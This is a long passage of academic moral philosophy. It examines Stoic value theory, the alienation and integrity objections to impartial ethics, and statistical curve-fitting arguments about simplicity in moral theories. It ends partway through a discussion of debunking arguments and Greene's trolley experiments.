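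Cicero argued that the Stoics faced a dilemma about health. If health gives people real reasons, the Stoics agree with Aristotle's followers that it is a minor good and differ only in wording. If it doesn't, they should agree with Aristo of Chios, an early Stoic who thought that among things that are neither virtue nor vice, none is preferable to another. A virtuous person would then have no basis for choosing among such things.

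The Stoics answered with the example of an archer, who does everything he can to hit the target but isn't a worse archer if a gust of wind spoils the shot. Epictetus compared life to a ball game, in which good players care about handling the ball well without thinking the ball itself is good. These comparisons show that someone can aim seriously at a thing without making her happiness depend on getting it, but they don't explain why she should aim at that particular thing. The archer could shoot at a different target and lose nothing, but a father with a sick daughter can't practise his skill on something other than her recovery.

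A Stoic would say that nature chose the father's target, whereas the archer's is arbitrary. According to the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, the Stoics thought that some preferred things, such as strength and keen senses, were worth having partly for their own sake. This makes their position more sensible, but it also means that things other than virtue have final value, even if the Stoics don't call them good. They would have a single principle about what makes people happy and several basic reasons for choosing things. Sedley remarks that giving "good" a distinctly moral sense had a serious drawback, because the Stoics had to deny that the word, properly understood, had any other sense.

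A Stoic would still praise the woman's week at the bedside. On this view, her loyalty and honesty were good whatever came of them, so she gets more credit than a hedonist would give her for telling the painful truth about the brother. She also had reason to comfort her friend. But the Stoic denies that anything bad happened when he died, and most people are more confident that his death was bad than that a good thing must benefit everyone who has it.

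### The archbishop and the chambermaid

Impartial benevolence conflicts with attachment in a different way. A person who accepts it can agree that a friend's death is very bad, but he thinks a stranger's death is just as bad and that he has just as much reason to prevent it.

Godwin, in *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice and its Influence on Morals and Happiness* (1793), imagined a fire from which he could rescue either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* retells the case, Fénelon is about to write his novel *Télémaque*, and the chambermaid turns out to be Godwin's own mother. The argument is roughly:

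1. I ought to save the life that will do most for the general good.
2. Fénelon's book will make thousands of readers wiser and better.
3. The fact that the chambermaid is my mother doesn't change how much good either life will do.
4. So I ought to save Fénelon.

Godwin asked what magic there could be in the word "my". A son might answer that his mother brought him up. Godwin thought a benefactor deserves esteem for having helped a human being, whoever it was, so a stranger has as much reason as the son to esteem her. But the son is claiming that he owes her something because *he* was the child she looked after, even if she was no kinder than other mothers. General esteem for kindness doesn't cover that.

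The example also combines two questions, whether to rank people by their usefulness and whether to favour those close to us. Many readers dislike ranking people this way, and would dislike it just as much if the chambermaid were a stranger. They might still accept impartiality between people whose lives would do equal good. According to the encyclopedia, Godwin's idea of utility was closely tied to the growth of truth and wisdom, so his position looks more like perfectionism than utilitarianism. A hedonistic utilitarian would count the chambermaid's pleasures equally with the archbishop's and would favour him only for the pleasure his readers might get.

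Godwin later softened his view. In the preface to his novel *St. Leon* (1799), he wrote that private affections are inseparable from human nature and compatible with an active sense of justice. Utilitarians have since developed several versions of that idea, mostly in reply to critics of the 1970s and 1980s.

### The drowning wife and the hospital visitor

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Most impartial theorists would let him save her, perhaps because everyone does better when husbands and wives look after each other. Williams objected to this reasoning. If the man thinks both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations of this kind, he has "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough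 to move him.

So Williams's criticism applies even when an impartial theory gives the right answer. It applies to Kantian ethics as well as utilitarianism, since a follower of Kant might also check whether everyone could act on the same principle before jumping in.

Stocker gave a similar case in his 1976 paper on the split between people's motives and their values. You are in hospital after a long illness, bored and restless, and Smith comes across town to see you again. You thank him for being such a good friend. He protests that he is only doing his duty, and you slowly realise that he means it. He came essentially because he thought he ought to, or because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more or would be easier to cheer up, rather than because you are friends.

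Smith has done nothing wrong, and you may be just as cheerful by the end of the visit as if he had come out of affection. But you have learned that you lack something you thought you had. An impartial theorist can say that your disappointment is a bad effect and that Smith should have kept quiet. His silence would have spared your feelings but left you like Shelly Kagan's businessman, who died wrongly believing that his family loved him.

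*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes one reply as the "subsumption strategy". A utilitarian can care directly about particular people, and her concern for the general good may just *be* her concern for each of them. On this account, a better Smith would visit you for your sake, not as a means to a larger total. That makes the visit less cold, but he would care about every other patient in the same way. He would leave for the next ward as soon as someone there needed him slightly more, so he would be kind to you without yet being your friend.

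### Williams on integrity

Williams made a separate argument, using two cases, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), where J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Williams attacks it. In the first case, George is a chemist who badly needs work and has small children to support. A colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. In the second, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim will shoot one himself.

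A utilitarian would normally tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. The easiest way to object is to say that making such weapons and killing innocent people are simply wrong. The philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh points out that this was not Williams's objection. Williams thought the utilitarian was "probably right" about Jim. His argument concerned the place of a person's commitments in the calculation:

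1. For a utilitarian, George's opposition to the weapons counts only through its effects, such as the distress he would feel at making them.
2. The other chemist's plans can therefore settle what George ought to do, because they affect how much good each of his options would produce.
3. A deep commitment isn't just one more source of satisfaction or distress for George. His life is built partly around it, and his actions come from it.
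4. To require him to drop it whenever the totals go against it is to separate him from his own actions, and so to attack his integrity.

"Integrity" here means something like wholeness, so a dishonest person could have it. Williams also drew on the hedonistic paradox to argue that a utilitarian who treats people's projects only as amounts of satisfaction has misunderstood why those projects satisfy anyone.

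Railton (1984) gives a strong answer to part of this in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. People often form their deepest commitments when they are young, in a particular family and class, and they lose some autonomy if they never examine those commitments. Railton also observes that women's demands for equality disrupted projects around which many men had built their lives. Those men may have felt they were losing part of themselves, but this was a poor argument against equality. So the depth of a commitment can't by itself show that other people should accommodate it. Williams's third step still seems right, though, because George would misdescribe his reasons if he said he was refusing the job to avoid feeling bad.

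### Wolf's saints

Values other than love also suffer when one aim governs everything. In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) describes two kinds of people who are as morally good as possible. The Loving Saint finds happiness in making others happy, while the Rational Saint wants what most people want but gives it up out of duty. Both spend so much time feeding the hungry or raising money that they can't read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. They also find it difficult to have a sarcastic sense of humour, because they ought to look for the best in people.

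An Olympic swimmer also gives up a lot, but Wolf thinks the swimmer simply wants to swim more than to do other things. The saint can keep his other desires only if they are morally acceptable, so in her view his desire to be good does more than outweigh them. Wolf wonders whether the Loving Saint ever loved fishing if he cheerfully gives up his fishing trip whenever someone needs help.

Utilitarians can reply that the world would be less happy if everyone tried to be a saint, and that even a devoted utilitarian will do more good if she takes some time off. Wolf accepts both points but says that the utilitarian still values her hobbies as "a contribution to the general happiness". Someone else might grow roses because they are beautiful and delicate, and refuse to exchange them for a hobby that would make people happier. In Wolf's view, the happiness his roses bring is a result of his valuing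 them in this more direct way, not his reason for valuing them.

Adams (1984), in *Saints*, objects that real saints have fascinated almost everyone who met them and have rarely been dull. *Hip to Be Square*, a later reply, adds that saints are more complicated than either of Wolf's types. Both replies make sainthood more attractive, but neither shows that someone who values roses for their contribution to happiness values them as the gardener does.

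Wolf thinks that a perfect follower of a moral theory can have flaws even if the theory's account of morality is sound, because people also have good nonmoral reasons for how they live. She therefore doesn't claim to have refuted utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. A utilitarian about right action could agree with her, but a monist about the good would find it harder, since she claims that wit, style and skill are worth having apart from how much happiness they produce.

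### Hare, Railton and Parfit

Utilitarians have mostly replied by distinguishing a standard of right action from a decision procedure. R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) describes two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow the simple principles and loyalties they grew up with. At the critical level, they give equal weight to everyone's preferences and ask which loyalties people ought to have. Hare argued that an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias could do all his thinking critically, but that human beings are slow, ignorant and partial to themselves, so they should usually rely on their intuitions. He thought that if mothers cared equally about every child in the world, children would be worse looked after than they are now.

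Railton describes a similar person, John, an attentive husband who explains that people should help those they are in a good position to help, and that he knows his wife's needs best. She might reasonably be hurt by this explanation. Juan, asked why he does so much for his wife, Linda, says that he loves her and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. He doesn't mention the general good until a friend presses him about needier people, and then he adds that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs. Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Such a person doesn't usually act in order to do the most good, but would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible.

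To show that this is psychologically possible, Railton describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning is spoiling his game. On a coach's advice, he learns to care about the play itself, and he then plays better and enjoys it more. His devotion to the game is real, even though he would have given up the new approach if it hadn't helped him win.

Cocking and Oakley (1995) reply that the problem lies in the condition governing Juan's marriage, not only in his motives. Railton can point out that most commitments are conditional and that people do end friendships over moral differences, but it matters what the condition is. If a woman drops a friend because he has become cruel, she is responding to something about him. If she would drop him because her friendships as a whole were no longer the best use of her life, he could lose her without having changed.

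Juan's attachment to Linda is stronger than that objection suggests. When she is depressed one week, he pays for an extra trip to see her, though he knows Oxfam could have used the fare to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that the well would have done more good, so Juan acts wrongly. But if Juan had been the kind of man who could stay at home, he might have been more cynical and self-centred, and might have done less good over his life. He may therefore have the best character available to him, even though it sometimes leads him to knowingly do wrong.

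Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, Clare helps her own child when she could have given a stranger a much greater benefit. Parfit suggested that this could be "blameless wrongdoing", because she acts from a love that it would be wrong for her to lose. He also considered self-effacing theories, which give anyone who accepts them reason to make themselves believe something else. In Railton's extreme example, a demon punishes humanity whenever people fail to think like Kantians. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians and perhaps to erase their own theory from human memory.

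Parfit and Railton are right that a theory can be true even if believing it has terrible effects. But if a theory that counts only happiness is true and self-effacing, a person who believes her friendships matter apart from happiness is mistaken, though her belief is useful.

### What the replies give back

Suppose the dying man had already lost consciousness when the woman arrived, and never woke up, but she sat with him anyway. If happiness is the only final good, the visit itself did no good, apart from any comfort she took in it. Hare's or Parfit's reply can add only that she was right to be the kind of person who would go, because such loyalty does good on other occasions.

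The comparison also shows how the loyalty could lose its justification. If psychologists found a way to bring up children who were equally happy and more helpful but formed no close friendships, a utilitarian who valued only happiness would have to recommend it. Someone who thinks friendship is valuable for its own sake might still accept the change for the extra help, but she would think that people had given something up. The replies explain why it is good that people *treat* friendship as valuable for its own sake, without implying that it is.

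Railton does say that it is, but for a different reason. He rejects the idea that happiness is the only intrinsic good and proposes a list including knowledge, autonomy, solidarity and beauty, with friendship as a case of solidarity. The right act contributes most to the weighted sum of these goods in the long run. He also notes that an act can contribute to a good by being part of it, as well as by causing it. Sitting with an unconscious friend could count in that way. But the list is what restores the value, and a monist can't adopt it. Without the list, a hedonist could think just as Juan does.

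Even the list leaves something out. Suppose a flood has cut off the town and the woman has the only vehicle that can get through. She can drive to her friend or take two strangers to another hospice, where each has a dying friend. Her promise aside, suppose the three friendships are equally close. If friendship is simply good, two such visits are better than one, and she ought to take the strangers. But she would probably go to her friend, and most people would understand why.

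Railton could say that she did the wrong thing from the best character she could have. Samuel Scheffler, whom he discusses, would go further and call her choice permissible, because he gives people a prerogative not to produce the best outcome every time. But she might think that going the other way would have let her friend down, not just that she was allowed to choose as she did. She might also think that if the two strangers had been driving, they would not have owed her friend the same.

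## The case for simpler moral theories

Most objections to single-principle accounts rely on considered judgements that the accounts contradict. A monist can reply that those judgements are wrong. Such judgements are probably mistaken some of the time, and a theory that agreed with all of them would contain the same mistakes.

This reply is risky because a philosopher could use it to dismiss any objection. Its defenders have therefore used an idea from statistics to try to work out how much disagreement a theory can withstand.

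### Judgements as noisy data

Suppose a scientist hangs different weights from a spring, measures how far it stretches, and plots the results. A straight line passes close to most of the points but exactly through very few, while a curve with enough bends passes through all of them. If her ruler is accurate, the bends may reveal something about the spring, but if it is poor, they mostly reflect measurement errors, and the curve will predict her next result badly. Statisticians call this mistake overfitting. The opposite mistake, underfitting, is to use a line too simple to match what the measurements show.

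The economist Robin Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compared reflective equilibrium to fitting a curve to data. The data are people's judgements about particular cases, and the curve is a set of moral principles. Hanson pairs each set of principles with an account of how judgements go wrong, and scores the pair by multiplying two probabilities. The first, which measures fit, is the probability that people would make these judgements if the pair were correct. The second is the prior, which is how probable the pair seemed before anyone looked at the judgements.

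According to Hanson, priors usually favour simpler principles. If so, the more error we expect in our judgements, the more we should prefer the simpler of two theories, because large errors produce patterns that we can easily mistake for real features. Two people can therefore agree about every case and still accept different theories. Someone who expects few mistakes and has no preference for simplicity will choose principles that follow her judgements closely, while someone who expects many mistakes and already finds one principle very plausible will keep that principle and treat the conflicting judgements as mistaken.

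The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) developed the idea in his doctoral thesis and thinks it is more than an analogy. He considers two extremes. If God told the scientist the right answers, she could reject any theory that missed one. If her instrument read "6" whatever she measured, she could rely only on her prior. Moral judgement falls between these extremes, and Beckstead thinks it is less reliable than most people believe. His evidence includes practices that whole societies accepted and we now find appalling, psychological research on bias, and sets of firm convictions that contradict one another.

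Beckstead argues that scientific standards can apply to moral philosophy even though moral philosophers don't make observations. The argument uses an example from mathematics, where nobody makes observations either. Suppose we suspect that every function with a slope at each point has an unbroken graph, but we can't prove it and can only check functions one at a time, with a test that is wrong 20 per cent of the time. How much an apparent exception should worry us then depends on how plausible the rule was to begin with and how often the test fails. This seems right, although moral philosophers, unlike mathematicians, mostly can't hope to settle the matter with a proof.

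### Ten judgements and two theories

For example, suppose we have ten considered judgements. A complex theory with several basic values matches all ten, and a simple theory with one basic value matches eight. Before looking at the judgements, we thought the simple theory was 32 times as probable as the complex one. Each judgement has the same chance of being mistaken, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in another.

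Both theories match the same eight judgements, so these don't help us choose. If the complex theory is true, the other two judgements are correct, and if the simple theory is true, both are mistaken. With an error rate of 5 per cent, fit favours the complex theory by:

(0.95 ÷ 0.05)² = 19² = 361 to 1

That easily overcomes the simple theory's head start. Dividing 361 by 32, the complex theory wins by about 11 to 1. With an error rate of 30 per cent, fit favours it by much less:

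(0.70 ÷ 0.30)² ≈ 5.4 to 1

Dividing 32 by 5.4 now gives odds of about 6 to 1 in favour of the simple theory. The only change is that we trust the same judgements less. The odds favour the simple theory when the error rate is above about 15 per cent.

The small number of judgements matters too. If we had a hundred and the simple theory conflicted with twenty of them, fit would favour the complex theory by more than 20 million to 1, even at an error rate of 30 per cent. So frequent errors don't justify a simple theory when we have plenty of independent judgements to test it against.

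The result also depends heavily on the size of the head start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* describes one way to set it, a rule from the statistician Harold Jeffreys that halves a scientific law's prior probability for each unit of complexity. A law that is five units simpler therefore starts 2⁵, or 32, times more probable. Karl Popper pointed out that every straight line is also a parabola with zero bend, so "it is a line" can't be more probable than "it is a parabola". Hedonism raises the same problem if we describe it as a list of goods on which everything except pleasure has a weight of zero. One solution is to count only parabolas that bend, and only lists that give weight to at least two goods. It is still unclear how to apply the rule to moral theories, because Jeffreys measured complexity from a law's equation and nobody has an equation for the value of a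 good such as friendship.

A simple theory can start out more probable than any one version of pluralism even if we don't assume that moral truth is simple. Suppose pluralists must answer five yes-or-no questions, such as whether knowledge is good when it hurts and whether promises to the dead count, so that there are 32 possible versions of pluralism. If pluralism as a whole starts out as probable as the simple theory, and we divide its probability equally among the versions, each version starts out 1/32 as probable as the simple theory.

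But then the simple theory's advantage is smaller than it looked. At an error rate of 30 per cent, it is about six times as probable as the best-fitting version of pluralism. The other 31 versions also have some probability, however, and if each choice settles one of the ten judgements, pluralism as a whole is almost exactly as probable as the simple theory. Someone could therefore think hedonism more probable than any particular list of goods without thinking monism more probable than pluralism.

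### When the errors share a cause

Independent errors tend to cancel out. Beckstead imagines a compass that points north on average but may be off by up to 90 degrees in either direction. We can find north by watching it for long enough. If someone takes a single reading and resets the compass to waver around that direction, its readings still give us some evidence of where north is. But taking more of them will only make us more certain of a direction that is probably wrong.

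In the same way, the two judgements that the simple theory misses might both be about promises, and a strict upbringing might have produced both. In the extreme case, they are either both right or both wrong. The simple theory then needs only one piece of bad luck to explain them, so we no longer square the ratio:

| Chance of error | Relation between the errors | Fit favours the complex theory by | Result |
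|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Independent | 361 to 1 | Complex theory wins, 11 to 1 |
| 5% | Shared cause | 19 to 1 | Simple theory wins, 1.7 to 1 |
| 30% | Independent | 5.4 to 1 | Simple theory wins, 6 to 1 |
| 30% | Shared cause | 2.3 to 1 | Simple theory wins, 14 to 1 |

Even very reliable judgements can therefore fail to outweigh the simple theory if they would all go wrong together. Adding fifty more judgements about promises would make no difference if they had the same cause. Beckstead has seen philosophers reject hedonism about well-being mainly because of Nozick's experience machine, and he thinks nobody should find one such objection very convincing by itself. Minor variations on the thought experiment add little evidence. But some variations are designed to remove a suspected cause of error. Weijers, for example, gave a character called Boris a past divided between the machine and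 reality. If people still prefer reality in such a case, the suspected cause wasn't responsible for their preference.

Beckstead agrees that different *kinds* of counterexample make a much stronger case. If each kind has a separate cause of error, two kinds are enough to overcome a head start of 32 when the chance of error is 5 per cent, but it takes five when the chance is 30 per cent. Hedonism conflicts with judgements about knowledge, virtue, cruelty and false friends. The number of kinds here depends on whether one cause of error could explain several of these judgements.

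Beckstead also allows that a single counterexample can sometimes sink a theory. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, may attract someone who cares more about the quality of lives than their number. But suppose ten people are in agony, with a well-being of −100 each. If we add ninety people who suffer slightly less, at −90 each, the average rises to −91, so the theory implies that the outcome has improved. Beckstead thinks this objection is so strong because the theory's supporters were thinking of quite different cases and didn't intend this result, and because nearly everyone is sure that adding miserable people is bad. By contrast, a hedonist such as Roger Crisp knows exactly what his view implies about the experience machine.

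### Overfitting in ethics

Philosophers can also overfit by repairing a theory every time someone finds a counterexample. In *Moral Overfitting* (forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*), Audrey Powers argues that ethicists do little to guard against this. Powers distinguishes moral laws from moral models. A law helps to make an act right or wrong, while a model takes a description of a case and predicts whether the act is right. A model can be useful even if it is simplified or partly false, like a subway map.

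Powers's main example is Kant. His principle that we should treat humanity in every person as an end, and never merely as a means, makes no distinction between men and women. Yet Kant, like many people around him, accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. We can describe this as an extra parameter that makes the principle fit a common judgement, although Powers doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way. The addition is ad hoc, and a theory that can be adjusted to fit any judgement tells us very little. The extra parameter also leads to false predictions about other cases, such as women's place in public life, and prevents us from using the theory to discover that the original judgement was bad.

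The example of Kant on marriage is persuasive partly because we already know he was wrong. A reformer who extended a theory about persons to cover animals would also add a parameter, and many of her contemporaries might have called it ad hoc. Complexity is a warning sign, but we have to examine each addition to know whether it is a mistake.

Powers sees the same danger in the literature on runaway trolleys, where philosophers ask when someone may kill one person to save five. When a principle gives an unwelcome answer about a new case, they revise the principle and invent another case. The index of a 2022 book by the philosopher Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under "trolley problem", many with variations.

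Some of the usual scientific remedies don't work well in ethics. Scientists can set aside part of their data to test the finished model, but ethicists may not have enough good judgements to spare. Nor can anyone check directly whether it was right to turn the trolley, the way a forecaster can check whether it rained. Powers would use simplicity only to break ties between models that are equal in every other relevant respect, but in the example of the ten judgements, simplicity outweighed two failures of fit.

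Powers suggests being more careful about which cases we revise our models to fit. The best cases come from a simple rule and all call for the same kind of evaluation. "Harm one to save many" generates the ordinary trolley cases, including the one where you can push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. It doesn't obviously generate Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a deadly tractor is also heading for the five people in the trolley's path. Turning the trolley would make it hit someone else, and that collision would stop the tractor. If a model gives a strange answer there, Powers thinks the mistake may have been applying it to that case. Someone looking for an exceptionless moral law would still have to account for the Tractor Case.

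This advice doesn't help monists much. The best cases against hedonism come from a very simple rule, which is to keep the pleasure the same and change one other thing. The rule gives us Kagan's deceived businessman, Crisp's two lives that feel identical from the inside, and Ross's universes of virtuous and vicious people. We judge welfare in the first two cases and what is simply good in the third. By Powers's standard, these cases are some of the cleanest data we have. The advice is more of a problem for a pluralist who adds a value or an exception to her list after every peculiar case.

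### Does simplicity deserve a head start?

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross wrote that the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are the data of ethics, as perceptions are the data of natural science. He agreed that some of these convictions are illusions, but he thought we should reject one only if it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. He answered the complaint that his list of duties was unsystematic by saying that "loyalty to the facts" was worth more than a hastily reached simplicity.

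Ross's rule seems too strict if our judgements are unreliable. With an error rate of 30 per cent, we should expect about three mistakes in ten judgements, even if no two of them conflict. But we can't tell from the error rate which judgements are mistaken. If we accept the simple theory, we have to count the two judgements it fails to match among the mistakes, and we have no reason to do that unless we already have some reason to trust the theory.

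Hurka doubts that we do. He says that philosophers in the late twentieth century tended to prefer simple, austere theories of value, but that nobody has given a persuasive reason for this preference. He agrees that a theory should unify its values where it can, but not by ignoring values that seem compelling. If he is right, the two theories in the example should start out equally probable, and the complex one is then favoured by 5.4 to 1 even when 30 per cent of judgements are wrong. Expecting more error makes fit with our judgements count for less, but it doesn't by itself favour the simple theory.

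Beckstead says that we should rely more on our basic standards for judging theories, whatever they are, and notes that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin are deeply sceptical about simplicity as a standard in ethics. Hanson writes that expecting more error in our judgements "might, but need not" lead us to a very simple principle such as utilitarianism. If we distrust only some of our judgements, he recommends finding principles that fit the others and applying them to the doubtful area. For example, if we think grief distorts people's judgements about promises to the dying, we could look instead at promises between healthy people, and we would probably conclude that deathbed promises matter too.

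Whether we should favour simpler theories from the outset may depend on the kind of simplicity. The encyclopedia distinguishes parsimony (few kinds of thing in the world) from elegance (few, concise principles). Chappell (2021), in *Parsimony in Theories of Welfare*, argues that parsimony doesn't favour monism about welfare. A hedonist presumably doesn't think it more likely that there are few pleasures just because there would then be fewer valuable things. If we accept that some things are good for people, we already accept the property of being good for someone, and saying that knowledge has this property as well as pleasure adds no new kind of property.

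Chappell's point about parsimony is a good answer to the charge that pluralists believe in too many things. It doesn't answer the curve-fitting argument, which is about the number of principles and adjustable parts in a theory. Readers of Chappell's post also raised the familiar complaint that a bare list doesn't explain why its items are on it. A preference theorist can say that they are all good for us because we want them. But one reader noted that a preference theorist who appeals to what people would want under ideal conditions has to explain why those conditions matter and not others.

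Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, examines four accounts of why scientists should prefer parsimonious theories. He concludes that none of them supports the familiar appeals to parsimony for the views that everything is physical and that there are no abstract objects, and that parsimony about what exists has no evidential value in typical philosophical contexts. Bradley (2017), in *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories*, replies that the scientific reasons do carry over to philosophy. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, goes further than Huemer and denies that the more parsimonious of two theories is always more probable, other things being equal. Huemer's two examples aren't about ethics, so his argument gives defenders of single-principle moral theories at most a reason for caution.

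According to Velasco's review of his work, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober thinks simplicity counts in favour of a theory in some subjects but not in others, depending on background assumptions. Sober holds that simplicity counts only when it goes along with something else that makes a theory more credible. In one of his examples, two students hand in identical essays. The hypothesis that they worked together is better than the hypothesis that they worked separately, because it makes the match likely instead of an enormous coincidence.

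Sidgwick claimed that people praise knowledge, beauty and virtue roughly in proportion to the pleasure these bring. A monist could argue that hedonism predicts this match, whereas it might seem a surprising coincidence if the three were separate goods. But a pluralist can explain the match too, since people tend to enjoy what they already think is good.

Sober also shows that it can be hard to say which theory is simpler. Psychological egoists, who hold that people ultimately desire only their own good, attribute fewer basic desires to people than their opponents do, but they have to attribute more beliefs, such as the belief that helping a friend will bring some benefit in return. Hedonists about the good have a similar problem, because they need to explain why so many people make the mistake, as they see it, of valuing things other than pleasure. By Hanson's method, we should assess their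 principle together with that explanation. A specific explanation improves the fit because it leads us to expect those mistakes, but it also has to be plausible in itself. A hedonist who needs a different explanation for each of knowledge, friendship and virtue loses much of his theory's simplicity.

The philosopher of science Marc Lange thinks Huemer and Sober looked at too narrow a range of examples. They considered theories about what exists, but philosophers also try to state the norms behind an existing practice, such as giving scientific explanations. He argues that in these cases a single norm can be more credible than several that happen to give the same results. Some accounts of the good may try to state the norms behind our practice of valuing things. Lange's argument applies more clearly to them than to accounts that claim to describe moral truths that would hold whatever people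 valued. Even then, a single norm gains support only if it gives the right results, and monists and pluralists disagree about whether it does.

### Why simple theories attract people

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested a psychological explanation in 2011. When most of our judgements fit a pattern and a few don't, we tend to treat the exceptions as mistakes and replace them with whatever the pattern implies. This habit often serves us well. For example, people's guesses about which of two shapes is bigger mostly agree with the mathematical idea of area, and someone who learns to calculate area will rightly give up the guesses that don't.

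Dai thought this might also explain why people who reason in the same way accept different moral theories. Some may begin with different judgements, or hold the same ones more or less firmly. Others may begin with exactly the same judgements but meet the theories in a different order. If someone accepts the first theory that fits well enough, she drops the judgements that conflict with it. Another theory that would have fitted her original judgements just as well then seems to conflict with what she thinks.

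This would make people far too confident. In the example with a 30 per cent error rate, a person should favour the simple theory by about 6 to 1. Suppose she then changes her two awkward judgements to agree with it and forgets why she changed them. The simple theory now matches all ten judgements and the complex one only eight. If she repeats the calculation, she will favour the simple theory by about 174 to 1, although she has learned nothing new. She could check her judgements about shapes by cutting the shapes out of card and weighing them, but she has no similar way to check whether friendship is good in itself.

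An experiment could test Dai's explanation, but a survey that found different judgements among hedonists and pluralists wouldn't, because the judgements might have come before the theories. Researchers could ask people about thirty cases and then have them read equally persuasive introductions to the two theories, half reading the hedonist's first and half the pluralist's. People would answer again after each introduction and a few months later. If Dai is right, they should mostly change the judgements that conflict with the theory they read first, and the two groups should still differ after everyone has read both. By Hanson's method, the order should make no difference, because multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same result.

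The experiment would also need a group who read arguments against particular judgements without any general theory. If this group changed their minds as much as the others, the arguments would explain the change better than the appeal of a pattern. People might also profess simple theories because such theories are easier to defend, while still judging cases much as before. To test this, the researchers could ask questions and also offer participants real choices, such as whether to hear an unwelcome truth about their own results.

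## When an intuition may be explained away

A monist who thinks that some considered judgements are mistaken has to say which ones. One way to choose is to look at what causes people to make each judgement. A hedonist might argue that our ancestors survived better if they stood by their friends, so we would think loyalty good in itself whether or not it was. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

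Arguments that explain away a belief by its cause have a bad reputation, partly because they are easy to misuse. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) mentions a theory that Karl Marx held his views on alienation because he had a painful skin disease, which is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the theory is right, we would still have to read Marx's arguments to judge them. But the cause of a belief sometimes does matter. Someone who remembers forming a belief by tossing a coin has no reason to keep it.

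### The form of the argument

Kahane states the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person holds a judgement because of a certain cause.
2. That cause does not track the truth about what matters.
3. So the person is not justified in holding the judgement.

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. The cause has to explain the judgement so fully that it leaves no room for any good reason the person had. As for the second premise, a cause fails to track the truth if it would have produced the same judgement whether or not the judgement was true. A doting mother would admire her son equally for taking a job and for turning it down, so her admiration is no evidence of whether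 the job is worth taking.

Debunking a belief shows only that the person lacks justification for it. The doting mother's son may still be admirable. If we debunked the belief that loyalty is good in itself, we would lose a reason to believe it without gaining a reason to deny it. In the curve-fitting argument, a fully debunked judgement is one with a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, so it supports neither the theory that matches it nor the theory that doesn't. The hedonist would have one fewer awkward judgement to explain, but would still need a positive case for hedonism.

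Debunking matters most for judgements about final value, because they often have no support besides intuition. Someone who thinks friendship is good because it is friendship has no further reason to give if we discredit that thought, and neither does a hedonist who thinks pain is bad because of how it feels.

### Greene's trolley experiments

Critics often attack utilitarianism with examples in which it seems to require something terrible, such as a sheriff framing an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching half a dozen others. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, replies that we have little reason to build a moral theory around our reactions to such examples if evolution left us with those reactions.

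His main evidence came from the psychologist Joshua Greene, who wanted to know what causes people's judgements about trolley cases. Most people think it right to throw a switch that diverts a trolley away from five people and towards one, but wrong to push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Greene suggested that the thought of pushing someone to his death produces a strong emotional response, whereas the thought of throwing a switch doesn't, so people just count the lives.

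*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) describes how Greene and his colleagues tested this. They published two experiments in 2001, each with nine participants, who lay in a brain scanner, read a series of dilemmas and pressed a button to say whether an action was "appropriate". The second experiment used 22 personal dilemmas, 19 impersonal ones and 20 that had nothing to do with morality, such as which way to steer a turnip harvester. A dilemma was personal if the action was likely to cause serious bodily harm to particular people and did not do so by diverting an existing threat.

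Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and impersonal ones in areas associated with reasoning. The team also reported that people took an average of 6.8 seconds to approve of an action in a personal dilemma and 5.0 seconds to reject it, as if those who approved had to overcome their first reaction. A larger study in 2004 added 32 people and found the same broad pattern of brain activity.

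Singer offered an evolutionary explanation of these results. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. He argued that we therefore inherited a strong aversion to such acts but none to throwing switches, which are too recent for an aversion to have evolved. He thought that the few people who would push the stranger had overcome the aversion by reasoning and reached the right answer.

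### What the experiments can support

The response times were misleading. In one of the personal dilemmas, a young architect could push his unpleasant boss off a building, and nearly everyone rejects this at once. Suppose ten people answer this dilemma and the footbridge one. All ten refuse to kill the boss, after three seconds each. On the footbridge, five approve of pushing the stranger and five refuse, after seven seconds each. The average approval then takes 7 seconds and the average refusal 4.3, even though approving and refusing took equally long on the footbridge. When Greene's team removed dilemmas like the architect's, they found no reliable difference. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that they went against the prediction.

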